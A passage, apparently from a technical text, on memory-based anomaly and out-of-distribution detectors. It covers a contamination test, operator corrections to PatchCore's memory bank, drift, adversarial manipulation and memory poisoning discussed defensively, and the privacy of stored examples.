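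The paper proposes a test that requires no retraining. Contamination is likely if a linear classifier separates the suspect class almost perfectly but no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 0.65. The test identified 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated settings and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. It requires examples of the suspect class, and it can wrongly flag a problem that is merely hard. Among 24 standard benchmark pairs, it flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, which is difficult but not contaminated. Looking at the stored examples closest to the missed inputs can settle such cases.

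A wrong class label lowers label agreement for familiar inputs, as in the earlier example of ProtoAttend's noisy labels, but it does not affect a score that uses only distance.

Rare but legitimate cases cause repeated false alarms for the same kind of input. These alarms are easy to notice, and the obvious remedy is to add examples of that kind to the memory. One example may not be enough for a detector that uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, so the designer may have to choose a smaller k.

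### Letting operators correct the memory

Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested operator corrections on PatchCore, which compares patches of a product image with a memory of patches from flawless products. The corrections change the memory but not the encoder. When PatchCore flags a flawless product, an operator labels the image "normal" and the system adds the image's 784 patches to the memory. When PatchCore misses a defect, the system deletes the five stored patches closest to the image's most isolated patch.

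The study covered 15 kinds of product and material, with 20 random splits for each. Abbas and colleagues measured the results on images that never entered the memory. This matters because a corrected image later matches its own stored patches, so the AUROC on reviewed images rises towards 100% even when detection of new images gets worse.

With a full memory, corrections raised the AUROC from 0.826 to 0.972 for toothbrushes and from 0.900 to 0.998 for metal nuts. Six other categories stayed level or got worse, mainly because most of the added patches duplicated stored ones. Adding only patches that were unusually far from the existing memory removed the harm in five of those six, but it also reduced the final AUROC for toothbrushes to 0.927.

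Corrections helped more when the memory was small. When the memory started with ten flawless images per category, corrections significantly improved detection in 12 of the 15 categories and closed a median 66% of the gap to a full, uncorrected memory.

Reviewing the most uncertain errors first did no better than reviewing errors at random, with average improvements differing by less than 0.01 in every category. Abbas and colleagues explain that adding an image's patches fills a gap in feature space, which lowers the distances of all other images with patches near that gap, however uncertain those images were. An image's closeness to the threshold is therefore a weak predictor of how many others its correction will help.

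The sessions usually lasted long enough to correct every error, so the order in which images were reviewed hardly affected the final memory. This alone may explain most of the result. On metal nuts, however, reviewing uncertain images first reached the best AUROC after four reviews instead of nine, so order might matter for an operator who has time for only a few.

Both strategies were tested under easier conditions than real operators face. The simulation used the true labels to present only images that the detector had got wrong, whereas a real operator must also look through correct alarms and has no list of missed defects. The simulated operator also never made a mistake. A single defective image labelled "normal" can add as many as 784 wrong patches to the memory, ten times the 78 patches in the smallest memories.

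Deleting stored entries either didn't help or made detection worse. On toothbrushes, deletions alone lowered the average AUROC by 0.013. In a separate single-run test, Abbas and colleagues deleted the entries closest to the patch that had determined the score, and the AUROC fell from 0.811 to about 0.55. A stored patch that resembles a defect is also a close match for many flawless images, and deleting it removes that match.

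Storing confirmed defects in a second memory also failed, lowering AUROC by 0.299 for screws and 0.226 for pills compared with the standard corrections. Hopfield Boosting's second memory worked well, but the defect memory was built from only about 28 images, with an encoder that had not been trained to separate defects from normal examples.

### Drift after deployment

Legitimate inputs can also change over time. Abbas and colleagues mention new versions of a component, different lighting and recalibrated cameras. Legitimate inputs then differ more from the stored examples, so the detector flags more of them.

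A rising alarm rate alone does not identify the cause. The earlier detector flags 5% of ID inputs and 71% of OOD inputs, so if 1% of inputs are OOD, it flags 5.7% of all inputs. If drift doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%, the detector flags 10.6%. It would also flag 10.6% without drift if the share of OOD inputs rose from 1% to 8.5%. Labelling a random sample of the flagged inputs distinguishes the two cases, since about 93% of alarms would be false in the first and 43% in the second.

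If the cause is drift, the operator can add verified recent examples to the memory and reset the threshold using other recent examples. Verification requires labelling, but without it, any accepted OOD input would enter the memory and make similar inputs look more familiar. If the encoder needs retraining, the operator must also recompute all the stored vectors.

### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who knows the encoder can alter an input until its features resemble those of a stored example. This has the same effect as feature collapse, and the operator cannot detect it from the scores. Papernot and McDaniel successfully attacked their own nearest-neighbour method, which shows that comparing inputs with training examples is not a defence in itself.

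A distance-preserving encoder makes this manipulation harder in principle, because moving the features by a distance D requires changing the input by at least D/L₂. The protection is small if L₂ is large. With L₂ = 58, as in the ten-block example, an input change of about 0.017 could be enough to move the features by 1. A second, different encoder may expose some manipulated inputs, but it adds computation, and an attacker may be able to fool both encoders.

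An attacker who can add suitable examples to the memory can make later inputs look familiar without having to alter them so precisely. A system that accepts corrections should therefore record who added each entry and support removing it.

### The privacy of stored examples

A memory keeps information about individual training examples for as long as the detector is in use, which is a concern if the examples are medical images or customer records. Storing feature vectors instead of the original images does not make the examples anonymous. Anyone who has a person's image, the encoder and the memory can check whether that exact image is stored by encoding it and looking for an entry at distance zero.

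If a detector's raw score is the distance to the nearest stored example, anyone who sees a score of zero knows that the input has a stored copy. The distance to the 50th neighbour reveals much less about any one stored example, and reporting only whether an input was accepted reveals less still. Detectors such as ProtoAttend disclose stored examples directly, because they show people the ones they retrieve.

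Storing only class means avoids keeping individual vectors but loses the detail that helps when a class has several clusters. A small set of exemplars exposes fewer people, but it still exposes the ones it includes. Deleting someone's entry from a memory is simple, but it does not remove that example's influence on an encoder trained with it.
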